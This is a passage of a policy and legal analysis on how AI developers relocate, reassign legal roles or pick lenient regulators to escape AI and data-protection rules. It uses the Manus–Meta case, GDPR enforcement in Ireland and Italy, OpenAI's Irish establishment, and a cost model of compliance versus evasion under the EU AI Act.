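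Butterfly Effect began in Wuhan and Beijing and launched Manus in March 2025. Chinese state media and commentators celebrated it as the next DeepSeek, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). That spring the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that valued the company at about $500 million. Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) explains that since January 2025 US rules had banned some American investments in Chinese AI and required investors to report others to the Treasury. US authorities reportedly examined the Benchmark deal, and Fortune (2025) reports that Senator John Cornyn publicly attacked it for subsidizing America's biggest adversary in AI.

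In July 2025 the company shut its Chinese offices. It laid off dozens of people and moved its headquarters and senior engineers to Singapore. It also blocked Chinese internet addresses from its website and reportedly deleted its Chinese social media accounts. Lin's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?* attributes the move to uncertain access to American chips and growing scrutiny. Crellin adds that the move let the company avoid both American limits on investment and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad.

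This worked well for five months. In late December Meta announced that it was buying Manus, for more than $2 billion according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). Meta promised that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. The deal closed that month, and Manus staff reportedly worked from Meta's offices in Singapore.

On January 8, 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry said it would check whether the sale complied with China's rules on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment. In March, the Financial Times reported that China had barred two of the founders from leaving the country. On April 27, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the foreign investment and told the parties to undo it. O'Melveny points out that the one-sentence decision named the Manus "project" and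 no particular company, as if to show that the place of registration did not matter.

Export and data rules allowed China to investigate what had left the country, but not to reverse a change of ownership. The foreign investment security review, which dates from 2021, allowed it to do so without publishing its reasons. Foreign investors had often skipped this review because the measures set no specific penalty for failing to file. According to Withers, the most the review office could do was order the parties to restore the situation before the deal. That was a serious consequence for Meta, which had already absorbed the company. Its acquisition was the first completed deal that China ordered undone under these measures.

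Nicholas Cook, a lawyer at Nixon Peabody, told AFP that undoing Meta's acquisition of Manus might be impossible (Forster and Kua, 2026, *How China block of AI deal could stop 'Singapore-washing'*). But by June Meta had shut Manus staff out of its internal data systems and told its own employees to stop starting projects on the platform (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). The founders were then trying to raise $1 billion for a buyback. In August a group of former investors bought the company for $2 billion instead. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, took over Benchmark's old stake and became the largest shareholder, while Benchmark did not take part (Caixin, 2026, *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer*). Manus also said it would delete some of the user data it had gathered since December 29 (The Standard, 2026, *AI startup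 Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*). By September the founders were running Manus again. In October, *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026) described the company's failed attempt to capture opportunities outside China.

The move to Singapore made the company acceptable to an American buyer, and the company's price roughly quadrupled in eight months. But the move did not change where the founders, engineers and technology had come from, which is what the Chinese authorities reportedly looked at. It also left the founders within China's reach. Two of the people involved were in China, which seems to be part of the reason China could enforce an order against a Singaporean company and a Californian one. Meta also earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, which probably gave it a reason to comply.

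China has since turned the approach into a general rule. The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade* describes a 2026 framework under which technology, intellectual property or key staff can trigger a review even when the company being sold is not Chinese. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told AFP that founders must now either stay and grow in China or genuinely leave even sooner. The framework may therefore weaken China's control, because a company that leaves before it has built anything has much less for its home government to restrict.

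Of these methods, relocating requires a developer to give up the most. Butterfly Effect gave up staff, its home market and eventually its buyer. Relocation is also hard to hide, because outsiders can see layoffs, a new parent company, transferred patents and a website that suddenly blocks visitors from the home country. It helps mainly against rules that depend on a company's nationality, and the Manus case shows that a determined government can decide for itself what nationality a company has. It would help much less against a law such as the AI Act, which applies to any company that sells in the EU.

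### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights may qualify for the AI Act's partial open-source exemption. It can also truthfully say that it no longer controls what happens to the model.

Yew and colleagues worry most about "open-washing", in which a company takes the exemption and gives little in return. It might hold back documentation, require users to apply for access, or restrict how they use the model. It might also publish a model too expensive for almost anyone else to run. The Act leaves room for this because it does not define a free and open-source license. The company gets unpaid improvements from outside programmers and an advantage in hiring. It can also weaken rivals by giving away what they sell, which some critics call "AI dumping".

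Meta has long described Llama as open source, but its license requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat restrictions based on the number of users as incompatible with the open-source exemption, so calling Llama open source would not free Meta from the documentation duties. A regulator can find such a restriction by reading the license, which takes an afternoon.

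I have found no developer that published weights in order to escape a rule, and the Getty judgment suggests that doing so can backfire.

Offering the model for download in Britain counted as importing it, but offering the web version did not, because its users received no weights. Publishing the weights also costs the developer a lot of revenue, because it can no longer charge for access to the model.

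### Reassigning legal roles

Most laws on AI put heavier duties on the company that builds a product than on the one that uses it, so a builder has a reason to describe itself as a user. In data protection, the GDPR similarly places most duties on the "controller", who decides why and how to process personal data, and fewer on the "processor", who handles the data on the controller's behalf. Yew and colleagues cite Microsoft, which answered a demand to tell students about their data by arguing that the school was the controller, even though a school knows very little about what Microsoft's software does with the data.

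The AI Act creates similar openings for high-risk systems. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies the system or changes its intended purpose. A provider can therefore describe the purpose so narrowly that ordinary uses fall outside it, which shifts the duties to the deployer. A deployer can avoid the duties by adapting the system in ways that may not count as substantial modification. For example, a recruitment firm that wants a chatbot to rank job applicants could fine-tune the model on past hiring decisions or include a few of those decisions in each prompt. The results may be much the same, but the firm has a better argument that it modified nothing if it only changes the prompt.

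A developer may use a contract to pass the provider's legal duties to a customer. Each company may then say the other is responsible, and nobody does the testing. A well-advised customer will want a lower price or an indemnity before accepting those duties. A developer may also exclude a regulated use from the product's stated purpose, so a regulator should compare that purpose with the advertising. If the terms of use forbid ranking job applicants but the sales brochure shows a recruiter doing it, the ban is there only to satisfy the regulator.

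### How many moves were made to escape AI rules

In these cases, OpenAI, Google, Apple, Meta, Stability AI and Butterfly Effect each put an AI product, or the work behind it, beyond some regulator's reach. There is no proof that any of them did so to escape a law on the safety or transparency of AI models. OpenAI, Google and Meta were responding to data protection law, and Apple blamed competition law. There is no evidence that Stability AI had a legal motive.

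Butterfly Effect comes closest, because the American limits on investment and the Chinese limits on technology transfer both cover AI specifically. Even there, the motive is inferred from timing and press reports, and the company had commercial reasons to move. Caixin (2025) describes other Chinese AI startups, including the video company AIsphere, that moved or expanded overseas to reach global markets and avoid tensions between the United States and China. Moonshot's alleged use of chips in Thailand would be a case of avoiding export controls, which are not safety rules either.

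The count of zero is only limited reassurance that developers are not avoiding laws. The Commission could not enforce the AI Act's model rules until August 2026, so developers have had little enforcement to avoid. Companies seldom announce that they are avoiding a law, and some of the tactics that Yew and colleagues describe, such as choosing weak benchmarks, would leave no public trace. The count is still evidence against the claim that regulation has already driven developers abroad.

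### The offshore haven argument

In *Offshore*, an essay for the national security site Lawfare, Nussbaum (2023) predicts a problem worse than relocation, an AI version of offshore finance in which small jurisdictions make money by hosting what others forbid. He imagines a firm that wants to sell election disinformation in a neighboring country. A holding company in Bermuda licenses a model from Ireland, runs it in a rented data center in Brazil on data from a country with weak privacy law, and sends the profits to Guernsey. Each part might be lawful where it takes place, and no single regulator sees the whole operation.

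His best evidence is shipping. Owners register a large share of the world's big ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia, whose "flags of convenience" spare them stricter safety and labor rules. He argues that software will be even harder to control, because ships are large and easy to track. The countries that sell the flags also profit from them, which gives them a reason to continue.

None of the six cases looks like this. The companies went to or stayed in the United States and Singapore, where the capital, chips and customers are. OpenAI's withdrawal from Italy, which Nussbaum mentions as an early sign of companies adjusting to regulation, lasted only weeks.

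The shipping comparison also has a weakness. Flags of convenience work because international law gives the flag state almost exclusive authority over a ship on the high seas. No such rule gives Singapore exclusive authority over a company registered there, as Meta's case showed. Ships also have to enter port, where the coastal state can inspect and detain them whatever flag they fly. A country where a developer sells its model is in much the same position as that coastal state.

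Nussbaum's argument is stronger for people who do not need a large computing site. He concedes that in 2023 the most effective systems belonged to large firms with a lot to lose, but expects that to change as models become smaller and cheaper. It has already changed for his own example, a disinformation firm, which can download an open-weight model with its safeguards removed and run it in its own office, so it does not need to operate from Bermuda. Frontier training, however, still needs a large site full of chips that few countries have and that the US government increasingly controls. A haven for frontier training would need a government willing to defy the US and able to get the chips anyway, which rules out most of the places that offer flags of convenience.

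## Estimating when avoidance pays

Now that the AI Office can fine developers, whether they start avoiding the AI Act depends largely on how the cost of complying compares with the cost of getting caught.

### A game between governments and companies

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, describe the conflict as a game with three steps. A government first writes a rule for conduct on its own territory, where it has staff, courts and police. Each company then adapts its product, leaves the market, or moves the regulated activity to a country with lighter rules and keeps supplying its old customers. If companies move, the government either accepts the move or extends the rule to conduct abroad. Companies then respond to the wider rule, and the cycle can repeat.

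The three scholars call the move abroad "evasion" even when it is lawful. Google, for example, scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where it won its copyright case on fair use, and then let Europeans search the results. European copyright law did not apply to the scanning. A car maker could not avoid European rules this way, because customs officers can stop a car at the port.

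Congress took the third step in 2018. An appeals court had held that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in a European data center, so Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to produce such data wherever it is stored. The EU took this step from the start with the AI Act, which covered foreign providers before any provider had left.

Within one country the game has four possible outcomes. The government may decide not to regulate, companies may comply, some may comply while others get away with evasion, or companies may withdraw.

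The incentives change when many governments set rules at once. A country gains jobs and taxes from activity that relocates there, so it has a reason to keep its rules light, as Lancieri and colleagues say Ireland did within the EU. Governments also have a reason not to extend every law abroad, because a company that faces conflicting laws may have to build several products, which makes each of them worse or more expensive.

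This larger game also has four outcomes. Countries may keep separate rules and tolerate some avoidance, as they do with consumer protection. They may harmonize their rules, as competition authorities have partly done for mergers. Companies may adopt one strict jurisdiction's standard everywhere, as Apple did when it put the EU's mandatory USB-C socket on iPhones worldwide. Or the market may fragment, with different versions of a product in different countries and none in some. Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation for AI, with occasional cooperation among allies, because governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security.

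### A decision rule

The game describes a company's options but not the point at which one becomes better than another. A simple calculation can give a rough estimate of that point. Let *m* be the profit a developer makes in a market, *c* the cost of complying with its rules and *a* the cost of evading them. Let *p* be the chance that the regulator detects the evasion, *F* the fine, *q* the chance that the regulator collects it, and *L* the profit the developer loses if the regulator excludes it from the market.

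- Complying yields *m* − *c*.
- Evading yields *m* − *a* − *p*(*qF* + *L*).
- Leaving yields 0.

If staying is worthwhile at all, complying is better than evading when *c* is less than *a* + *p*(*qF* + *L*).

Two invented firms illustrate the rule. The large one has a worldwide turnover of 20 billion euros and an office in the EU. The AI Act's maximum fine for a firm of that size, 3 percent of turnover, would be 600 million. The firm would also lose its entire European profit of 1 billion if excluded. Complying costs 40 million and evading costs 10 million. The regulator has a one in ten chance of catching the firm and would certainly collect the fine. The expected cost of evading is therefore 10 million plus a tenth of the 1.6 billion in fine and lost profit, or 170 million, so the firm complies.

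The small firm has no office or assets in Europe. It earns 20 million euros there, which it would lose if excluded. Its costs and chance of detection are the same as the large firm's, but the regulator cannot collect any fine. The small firm would lose 20 million by complying and gain 8 million by evading, so it evades.

The table changes one input at a time, except for the small firm, where it has to change both the chance of collection and the fine. Amounts are in millions of euros.

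| Firm and change | Comply | Evade | Leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Large firm**, as described | 960 | 830 | 0 | Comply |
| Detection falls to 1 in 100 | 960 | 974 | 0 | Evade |
| Regulator can never collect | 960 | 890 | 0 | Comply |
| **Small firm**, as described | −20 | 8 | 0 | Evade |
| Regulator always collects a fine of 15 million | −20 | 6.5 | 0 | Evade |
| Detection rises to 6 in 10 | −20 | −2 | 0 | Leave |
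| Complying costs 10 million | 10 | 8 | 0 | Comply |

For the large firm, detection matters far more than collection. The firm starts to evade when the chance of detection drops below about 1.9 percent. If the regulator could not collect any money, that threshold would rise only to 3 percent. A detection rate that low is plausible for a duty such as safety testing, where the evidence is often only in the developer's own logs.

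If the threat of exclusion is not credible, the firm's decision to comply depends heavily on the chance that the fine will be collected. Suppose hospitals and ministries depend on the large firm's model, and the firm is confident that nobody will order it off the market. Then *L* is zero, and at the original one in ten chance of detection, the firm complies only if the chance of collecting the fine is above one half.

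Neither variable can make the small firm comply, because compliance costs more than the firm earns in Europe. Better detection eventually drives the firm out, which a regulator may want if the firm's model is dangerous. If the regulator wants the firm to stay and comply, the cost of compliance has to fall below 12 million. California's SB 53 lowers compliance costs somewhat by exempting developers with lower revenue from its heavier duties.

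When a move is lawful, the regulator has no violation to detect, so the move pays whenever it costs less than complying. The large firm would make it too, since moving would cost 10 million and complying 40 million. Only a new rule can stop it, such as the American rule of November 2026 on renting chips.

### Whether standards fall or spread

In a race to the bottom, one country relaxes its rules to attract mobile companies, others follow to avoid losing business, and all end up with weaker rules than they wanted. For this to happen, companies must move in response to differences in regulation, and governments must write rules with those moves in mind. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed the research on labor, environmental protection, corporate governance and banking, and found that both conditions hold only rarely. Standards usually differ because politics within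 each place differs.

There is better evidence of a race in enforcement. *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, by Konisky and Woods, examines how American states enforced federal rules on surface mining and air pollution over 35 years. The written standards were federal, but states adjusted their enforcement to what competing states did. As the theory predicts, they responded to laxer rivals but not to stricter ones. A similar race over AI might leave the statute unchanged but lower the chance of detection, the variable to which the large firm was most sensitive.

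By contrast, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's theory of the "Brussels effect" holds that a strict regulator can raise standards worldwide if it governs a large market, can enforce its rules, and regulates something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Companies must also find it cheaper to sell one compliant product everywhere than to make several.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the draft AI Act. In their account, a company first decides whether Europe is worth staying in. They put the EU at no less than 15 percent of the world AI market, its share of global GDP, while estimates based on spending and software sales were 20 to 22 percent. A company that stays then decides whether to sell its European version elsewhere. It will do so if maintaining two versions would cost more than it would lose by selling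 the compliant one to customers who do not require it.

That cost depends on how early in development the versions have to diverge. A company can easily switch off a label outside Europe that tells users they are talking to a machine, but a requirement that affects a model's initial training might force it to train twice, which would be extremely expensive for a frontier model. For this reason, Siegmann and Anderljung thought a Brussels effect was likely for some frontier models.

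They were less sure about enforcement. The draft allowed very large fines, but the Commission expected each member state to need only 1 to 25 additional staff, and violations might be harder to detect than under the GDPR. The AI Office now supervises frontier developers, so the staffing estimate does not apply to them, but the concern about detection does.

Which theory applies better depends on what triggers a rule. A country that regulates training is exposed to a race to the bottom, while the EU's rules on sales are better placed to produce a Brussels effect.

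### How companies responded to the GDPR

The usual evidence for a Brussels effect is that Google and Facebook changed their privacy policies for users everywhere when the GDPR took effect in May 2018. To find out how common this was, Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites, roughly weekly, from November 2017 to October 2019 (*Cost-Based California Effects*, 2022). The sample included 357 popular sites from outside the EU that served Americans. He measured changes in the text by computer and coded a smaller sample by hand.

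Many of the American sites changed their policies, but only a small minority extended GDPR-level protection to everyone. Amazon rewrote the policy on its European sites but left the American one unchanged. WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, did much the same. Pinterest showed everyone the same text but reserved several rights for Europeans. In a summary for ProMarket, Frankenreiter called Google and Facebook "outliers, not the norm." The method is limited because a policy records what a company promises, not what it does with the data.

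In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before the GDPR and six months after, and counted the outside companies, such as advertisers and analytics firms, that each site contacted when a page loaded. The number immediately fell 7.6 percent for European sites with European audiences. It also fell 2.2 percent for sites outside the EU with audiences outside the EU, which the GDPR did not cover.

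This spillover is real, but small and brief. By November 2018 the sites beyond the law's reach were contacting more outside companies than before it took effect. Peukert and colleagues note that foreign firms did not know how widely the GDPR would apply, so some may have cut back as a precaution and resumed when no one took action against them.

Less popular sites made most of the changes. This is consistent with the example of the small firm that evades, because removing a tracking tool costs a website very little, and when *c* is close to zero even a slight risk makes compliance worthwhile. Google lost less business than other suppliers of these tools and gained market share.

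In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and found that the rate of new launches fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of launches, so the missing apps included some that would have become popular.

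Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the GDPR's new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app it had already built. The store data are weaker evidence that the GDPR caused the drop in apps, because the law also covers foreign developers and so left no clean comparison group. Other changes in the app market may account for part of the drop.

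Together these studies suggest that companies facing a strict foreign rule more often make a separate version of a product or drop it than follow the rule worldwide. None of the three measured whether companies relocated. App developers and websites are also a poor guide to how a frontier developer would behave, because it has far more revenue to protect and cannot cheaply train a second model.

The evidence on avoidance of AI rules is still limited to a handful of cases. Lancieri and colleagues cite Apple's and Meta's decisions to withhold models from Europe, which they see as both pressure on regulators and a response to legal uncertainty. But they think evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies know that governments can extend their laws.

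### What the calculation leaves out

The rule assumes that a developer earns the same profit from a market whether or not it complies, but some customers may buy only from developers that do. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study of organizations in four African countries, distinguishes firms that the Act covers directly from firms that feel its effects through customers' contracts, audit clauses and requests for evidence. Reputation can matter even where the Act's legal reach is uncertain. Suppose half of the small firm's European profit comes from customers who demand proof of compliance. If the firm evades, the cost of evasion uses up the remaining 10 million in profit, and the risk of exclusion makes leaving the better choice.

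Reputation may also explain why some companies go further than the law requires. Frankenreiter suggests that a few companies extended European privacy rights worldwide for good publicity or to build a brand around privacy. He doubts that the cost of keeping two versions was an important reason.

Investors look beyond a single year's profit. If they expect an exclusion to last three years, *L* triples, and the large firm would evade only if the chance of detection were below about 0.8 percent. But a buyer can also reward a firm for relocating, as Meta did with Manus.

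A developer also has to consider private lawsuits, which do not depend on a regulator's budget. The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors is about twice the fine the large firm faces in the example. Evading a safety rule could increase what a developer pays in a lawsuit if a victim's lawyers obtain internal emails showing that the company knew which safety measures it was skipping.

Finally, other governments may try to attract the developer. In ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several of the previous administration's AI safety measures, as a possible invitation to shift operations to the United States. A host government can lower the cost of evasion with subsidies and the chance of detection by refusing to help foreign investigators. It can also threaten trade retaliation if a regulator excludes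 its company. For the large firm, evasion has an expected cost of 170 million euros, of which the risk of exclusion accounts for 100 million and the fine for 60 million. A credible threat of retaliation would therefore remove more of the deterrent than refusing to help collect the fine.

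## Choosing which authority enforces the rules

A developer's chances of being caught and of actually being shut out of a market depend on which authority handles its case. Some regulators have too few staff to find violations, and some are in countries that would lose jobs and tax revenue if the developer left. Under the GDPR, a company has some influence over which regulator it gets, because that depends on where its main European office is.

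### How the GDPR's one-stop shop works

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop," a company that operates across the EU has a single regulator, the lead authority, for its cross-border cases. Suppose Marram, the hypothetical developer, opens a European headquarters in Lisbon, and a user in Hamburg complains that its chatbot makes up facts about him.

The Portuguese regulator leads if Lisbon is Marram's main establishment. Normally that is the company's central administration in the EU, unless managers at another EU office decide why and how to process personal data. The EDPB, the board of national regulators, said in February 2024 that a headquarters counts only if it takes those decisions and can have them carried out, so a sales office is not enough. In 2019 the French regulator fined Google 50 million euros over how it obtained consent on Android phones. Google argued that the case belonged in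 Dublin, but the regulator found that Google's Irish company had no say over the processing. A company without a main establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so every national regulator can act against it.

If Lisbon does qualify, the Hamburg complaint goes through these steps:

1. The Hamburg regulator passes the complaint to Lisbon but keeps a say in the outcome as a "concerned" authority.
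2. The Portuguese regulator investigates and sends a draft decision to all the concerned authorities.
3. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", for example that the draft misses a violation.
4. If the Portuguese regulator accepts an objection, it circulates a new draft, and the others have two weeks to respond. If it rejects the objection, the dispute goes to the EDPB.
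5. The EDPB rules on the disputed points by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it cannot reach two thirds within two months.
6. The Portuguese regulator issues a final decision that follows the ruling. Marram can challenge that decision in the Portuguese courts.

Hamburg can therefore make the result stricter, but only once Lisbon has written a draft, and it has few ways to hurry the investigation before then. This gives Marram a reason to prefer Lisbon. According to the trade site PPC Land, the Portuguese regulator opened 3,201 proceedings in 2025 and imposed two fines totaling 47,000 euros.

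A regulator that is not the lead authority can still act alone when a case substantially affects people only in its own country or when the lead authority declines a case. In urgent matters, it can also take provisional measures for up to three months.

### Ireland's record

Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and TikTok all run their European business from Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads many of the largest cases. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary, *DPC Annual Report 2025*, the DPC received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45 percent more than the year before. In the foreword to its own *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), the DPC noted that many people had used AI to prepare their complaints, which made the paperwork longer and more complex.

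Most of these cases are small and domestic. The DPC concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025 and issued 10 final decisions. At the end of the year it had 87 statutory inquiries open, 53 of them cross-border, according to the law firm Maples. At ten decisions a year, it would need almost nine years to clear all 87, even if it opened no new ones.

The DPC has imposed 4.04 billion euros in fines since May 2018. It imposed 652 million of that in 2024, as the Irish Examiner's *Data Protection Commission issued fines of €652m in 2024* reported, and 531 million in 2025, nearly all of it in one decision on TikTok's data transfers. But the privacy campaign group noyb said in September 2025 that the DPC had collected only 0.6 percent of its fines against large companies. Many of the uncollected fines were under appeal, and the courts may still uphold them.

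Big cases take years, and in the early ones other regulators thought the Irish drafts too lenient.

| Case | Inquiry began | Decision | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WhatsApp**, information given to users | 2018 | 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| **Facebook**, legal basis for personalized ads | 2018 | 2022 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| **LinkedIn**, behavioral analysis and ads | 2018 | 2024 | No objections from other regulators | €310 million |
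| **Meta**, 2018 data breach | 2018 | 2024 | No objections from other regulators | €251 million |

In the first two cases the EDPB required a much higher fine, and in a 2023 case on Meta's data transfers it required one where Ireland had proposed none. It also told the DPC to open a new investigation into Meta's use of sensitive data. The DPC sued to overturn that instruction and lost in the EU's General Court in January 2025, almost seven years after the original complaints. The last two rows suggest that Irish drafts have moved closer to what other regulators expect, but not that the DPC has become faster.

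### The charge that companies picked a lenient regulator

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, has criticized the DPC for years. According to Agence Europe, the council found that the EDPB had overturned 75 percent of the DPC's decisions in European cases in favor of stricter enforcement. That figure comes from a small number of decisions, but they were the important ones. The council also found that 83 percent of cross-border complaints to the DPC ended in an "amicable resolution", a settlement between the complainant and the company. EDPB guidelines advise against such settlements for repeat offenders and for cases that affect many people.

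The claim that companies chose Ireland for its regulator is harder to support. Google and Facebook set up in Dublin in the 2000s, before the one-stop shop existed, and low corporate tax was an obvious attraction. The GDPR later made the DPC the lead regulator for the many companies that Ireland's tax policy had helped attract. A company arriving today, however, can look up the DPC's record before choosing Ireland. Critics were not reassured by the September 2025 appointment of Niamh Sweeney, who had worked for Meta for nearly eight years, as one of the three Irish commissioners.

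The European Commission defended Ireland in public. When members of the European Parliament asked for legal action against Ireland, Didier Reynders, the justice commissioner, replied that it was too early to judge how well cooperation between regulators worked, according to the law firm Hunton. The campaigners then complained to the EU Ombudsman that the Commission was not collecting the facts it needed. In June 2022 the Commission called that claim "unfounded", as RTÉ's *EU Commission rejects criticism of GDPR monitoring in Ireland* reported.

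The Commission was less relaxed in private. The Irish Times' *Data regulators told to provide regular reports on big tech investigations* (2023) quotes briefing notes from May 2022 that advised Reynders to tell the head of the DPC it was "crucial" to make progress as quickly as possible. By January 2023 the Commission was requiring national regulators to report regularly on their big tech cases, which seems to concede part of the Ombudsman complaint.

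### What the 2025 procedural regulation fixes

In November 2025 the EU adopted Regulation 2025/2518, which sets common procedures for cross-border GDPR cases. National regulators had been using different tests for whether a complaint was admissible, and lead authorities had no deadline for finishing a case. The regulation sets one admissibility test and gives the lead authority 15 months to send out a draft decision, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. The European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement* describes the Parliament's proposal for a shared electronic file that would let other regulators follow a case and prepare objections from the evidence.

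Under these limits, the DPC would have had to circulate its LinkedIn draft by about the end of 2020, not in 2024. But the regulation covers only cases that begin after April 2, 2027, according to the law firm Matheson, so inquiries already open in Dublin can continue at the old pace. The location of a company's main establishment still determines its regulator.

### OpenAI's move to Irish supervision

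When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it had no establishment in the EU, so any national regulator could act against it. Italy's regulator, the Garante, acted first with an order on March 30, 2023 that took ChatGPT offline in Italy, and kept investigating after the service returned. It concluded that OpenAI had trained its models on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, had told people too little about it, had no system for checking users' ages, and had failed to report a data breach.

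Meanwhile, OpenAI was moving under a different regulator. It incorporated OpenAI Ireland on March 24, 2023, four days after the breach and six days before the Italian order. Companies usually plan a subsidiary for longer than four days, so the timing may be a coincidence. On February 15, 2024, three weeks after the Garante began formal sanction proceedings, the DPC recognized the Irish company as OpenAI's EU establishment.

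The Garante sent Dublin the violations it thought were still going on (Garante, 2024) and kept those it regarded as finished. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI 15 million euros for the finished violations and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

On March 18, 2026, a Rome court annulled the whole decision. The judgment of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) addresses only whether Italy could decide the case, not whether OpenAI broke the law. The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company acquires an EU establishment halfway through a case, so Judge Damiana Colla relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a regulator has already made a final decision.

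The Garante argued that the opinion concerned only continuing violations. Colla pointed out that the opinion is described as "mainly" about such violations, so it could also cover others. She also thought it backwards to make competence depend on whether a violation had ended, because a court would have to examine the merits before it knew who could hear the case. Other national regulators had already sent Dublin their files on the same conduct.

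*Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), an analysis on the European Law Blog, finds this unpersuasive. It accepts that Italy may have lost competence over the case but questions whether Ireland ever gained it, because a lead authority's competence comes from the company's EU establishment and OpenAI launched before it had one. If that is right, no regulator in Europe can now punish what OpenAI did in those first months. About a dozen European authorities are separately investigating the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment. On the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could void all of those proceedings by opening a genuine European headquarters a month before the first fine.

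This worry rests on one judgment by a first-instance court. The Garante said in March 2026 that it could not decide whether to appeal until it had read the court's reasoning. The reasoning became public in May, and there has been no public sign of an appeal since. The Court of Justice could settle the point if another national court referred the question.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has so far issued no final decision on ChatGPT's launch, but it has acted in other cases. In May 2025 it closed a complaint against OpenAI by amicable settlement (Data Protection Commission, 2025). The complaint had been lodged with the Dutch regulator 19 months earlier, and the Dutch took six of those months to pass it on. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the DPC with getting results without fines. Under pressure from the DPC, Meta stopped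 training on Europeans' public posts for almost a year, then resumed with better notices and an easier way to object. X agreed to stop using EU users' posts to train its Grok chatbot after the DPC took it to court. An authority that can stop a practice quickly may not need a fine to get changes, although a settlement gives other developers little idea of what the law requires.

In November 2026 Italy's regulator, the Garante, bypassed the Irish regulator and fined Meta 805 million euros because the Facebook app read the photo galleries on Android phones without specific consent. Meta can close the case for half that amount if it complies (Rijo, 2026, *Meta can halve Italy's €805m Facebook fine by complying, decision shows*). Meta argued that the case belonged in Ireland, but the Garante used Italian rules based on the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which covers access to people's devices and has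 no one-stop shop (Stan, 2026, *Italy fines Meta €805m over Facebook gallery access*). A regulator could use the same approach against an AI assistant that reads files on a user's phone, but it would do little against a developer that trains on scraped web pages.

### The AI Act's two tracks

Under the AI Act, the AI Office supervises every provider of a general-purpose model, wherever its European office is, so OpenAI's choice of Dublin does not affect who enforces the Act's rules for these models.

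National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Unlike under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a system causes a problem can start a case without waiting for the company's host country. It must tell the other national authorities about any ban or withdrawal it orders, and if another country objects, the Commission decides. The AI Office also has a role when a developer builds a system on its own model, as with a chatbot. The Commission wanted to enlarge that role, and MLex's *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback* reported resistance from Italy, Germany and several other governments, which saw the plan as a threat to their own regulators.

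Neither track has much capacity. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The unit can request access to frontier models and test them, and it has to cover every large developer worldwide that sells in Europe. At national level, only eight of the 27 member states had notified a single contact point for the Act by March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming their authorities. A company with a high-risk system might have struggled to find out which office would supervise it.

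A central supervisor also concentrates political pressure. Because the Commission both enforces the rules and negotiates the EU's trade deals, a government that wants leniency for its developers can pressure it by threatening tariffs. The Commission fined Google 890 million euros under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026, according to World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind*. That is some evidence that it will accept a dispute with Washington, though it has yet to show the same resolve over a frontier model.

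### Shopping among national sandboxes

Companies may still be able to shop among regulators within the national track. The Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a new AI system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns of "sandbox arbitrage". If national regulators run their sandboxes and interpret the Act differently, companies will apply where the interpretation suits them.

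Governments have a reason to compete for these companies. Sandboxes spread quickly among financial regulators after Britain opened the first in 2016, and Ahern cites studies that link them to more venture capital investment in financial technology. By 2024, about 70 percent of EU member states had one, without a common EU framework. Ahern thinks several governments are moving early on AI partly to make their countries attractive places to launch.

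A company that follows its sandbox plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what it does in the sandbox. It also gets a report that other authorities have to take into account in its favor, so a generous reading in one country could help the product throughout the EU market. The company cannot get the law relaxed, and it does not leave with a presumption that its product complies. Ahern expects both limits, along with worries about confidentiality, to put some companies off.

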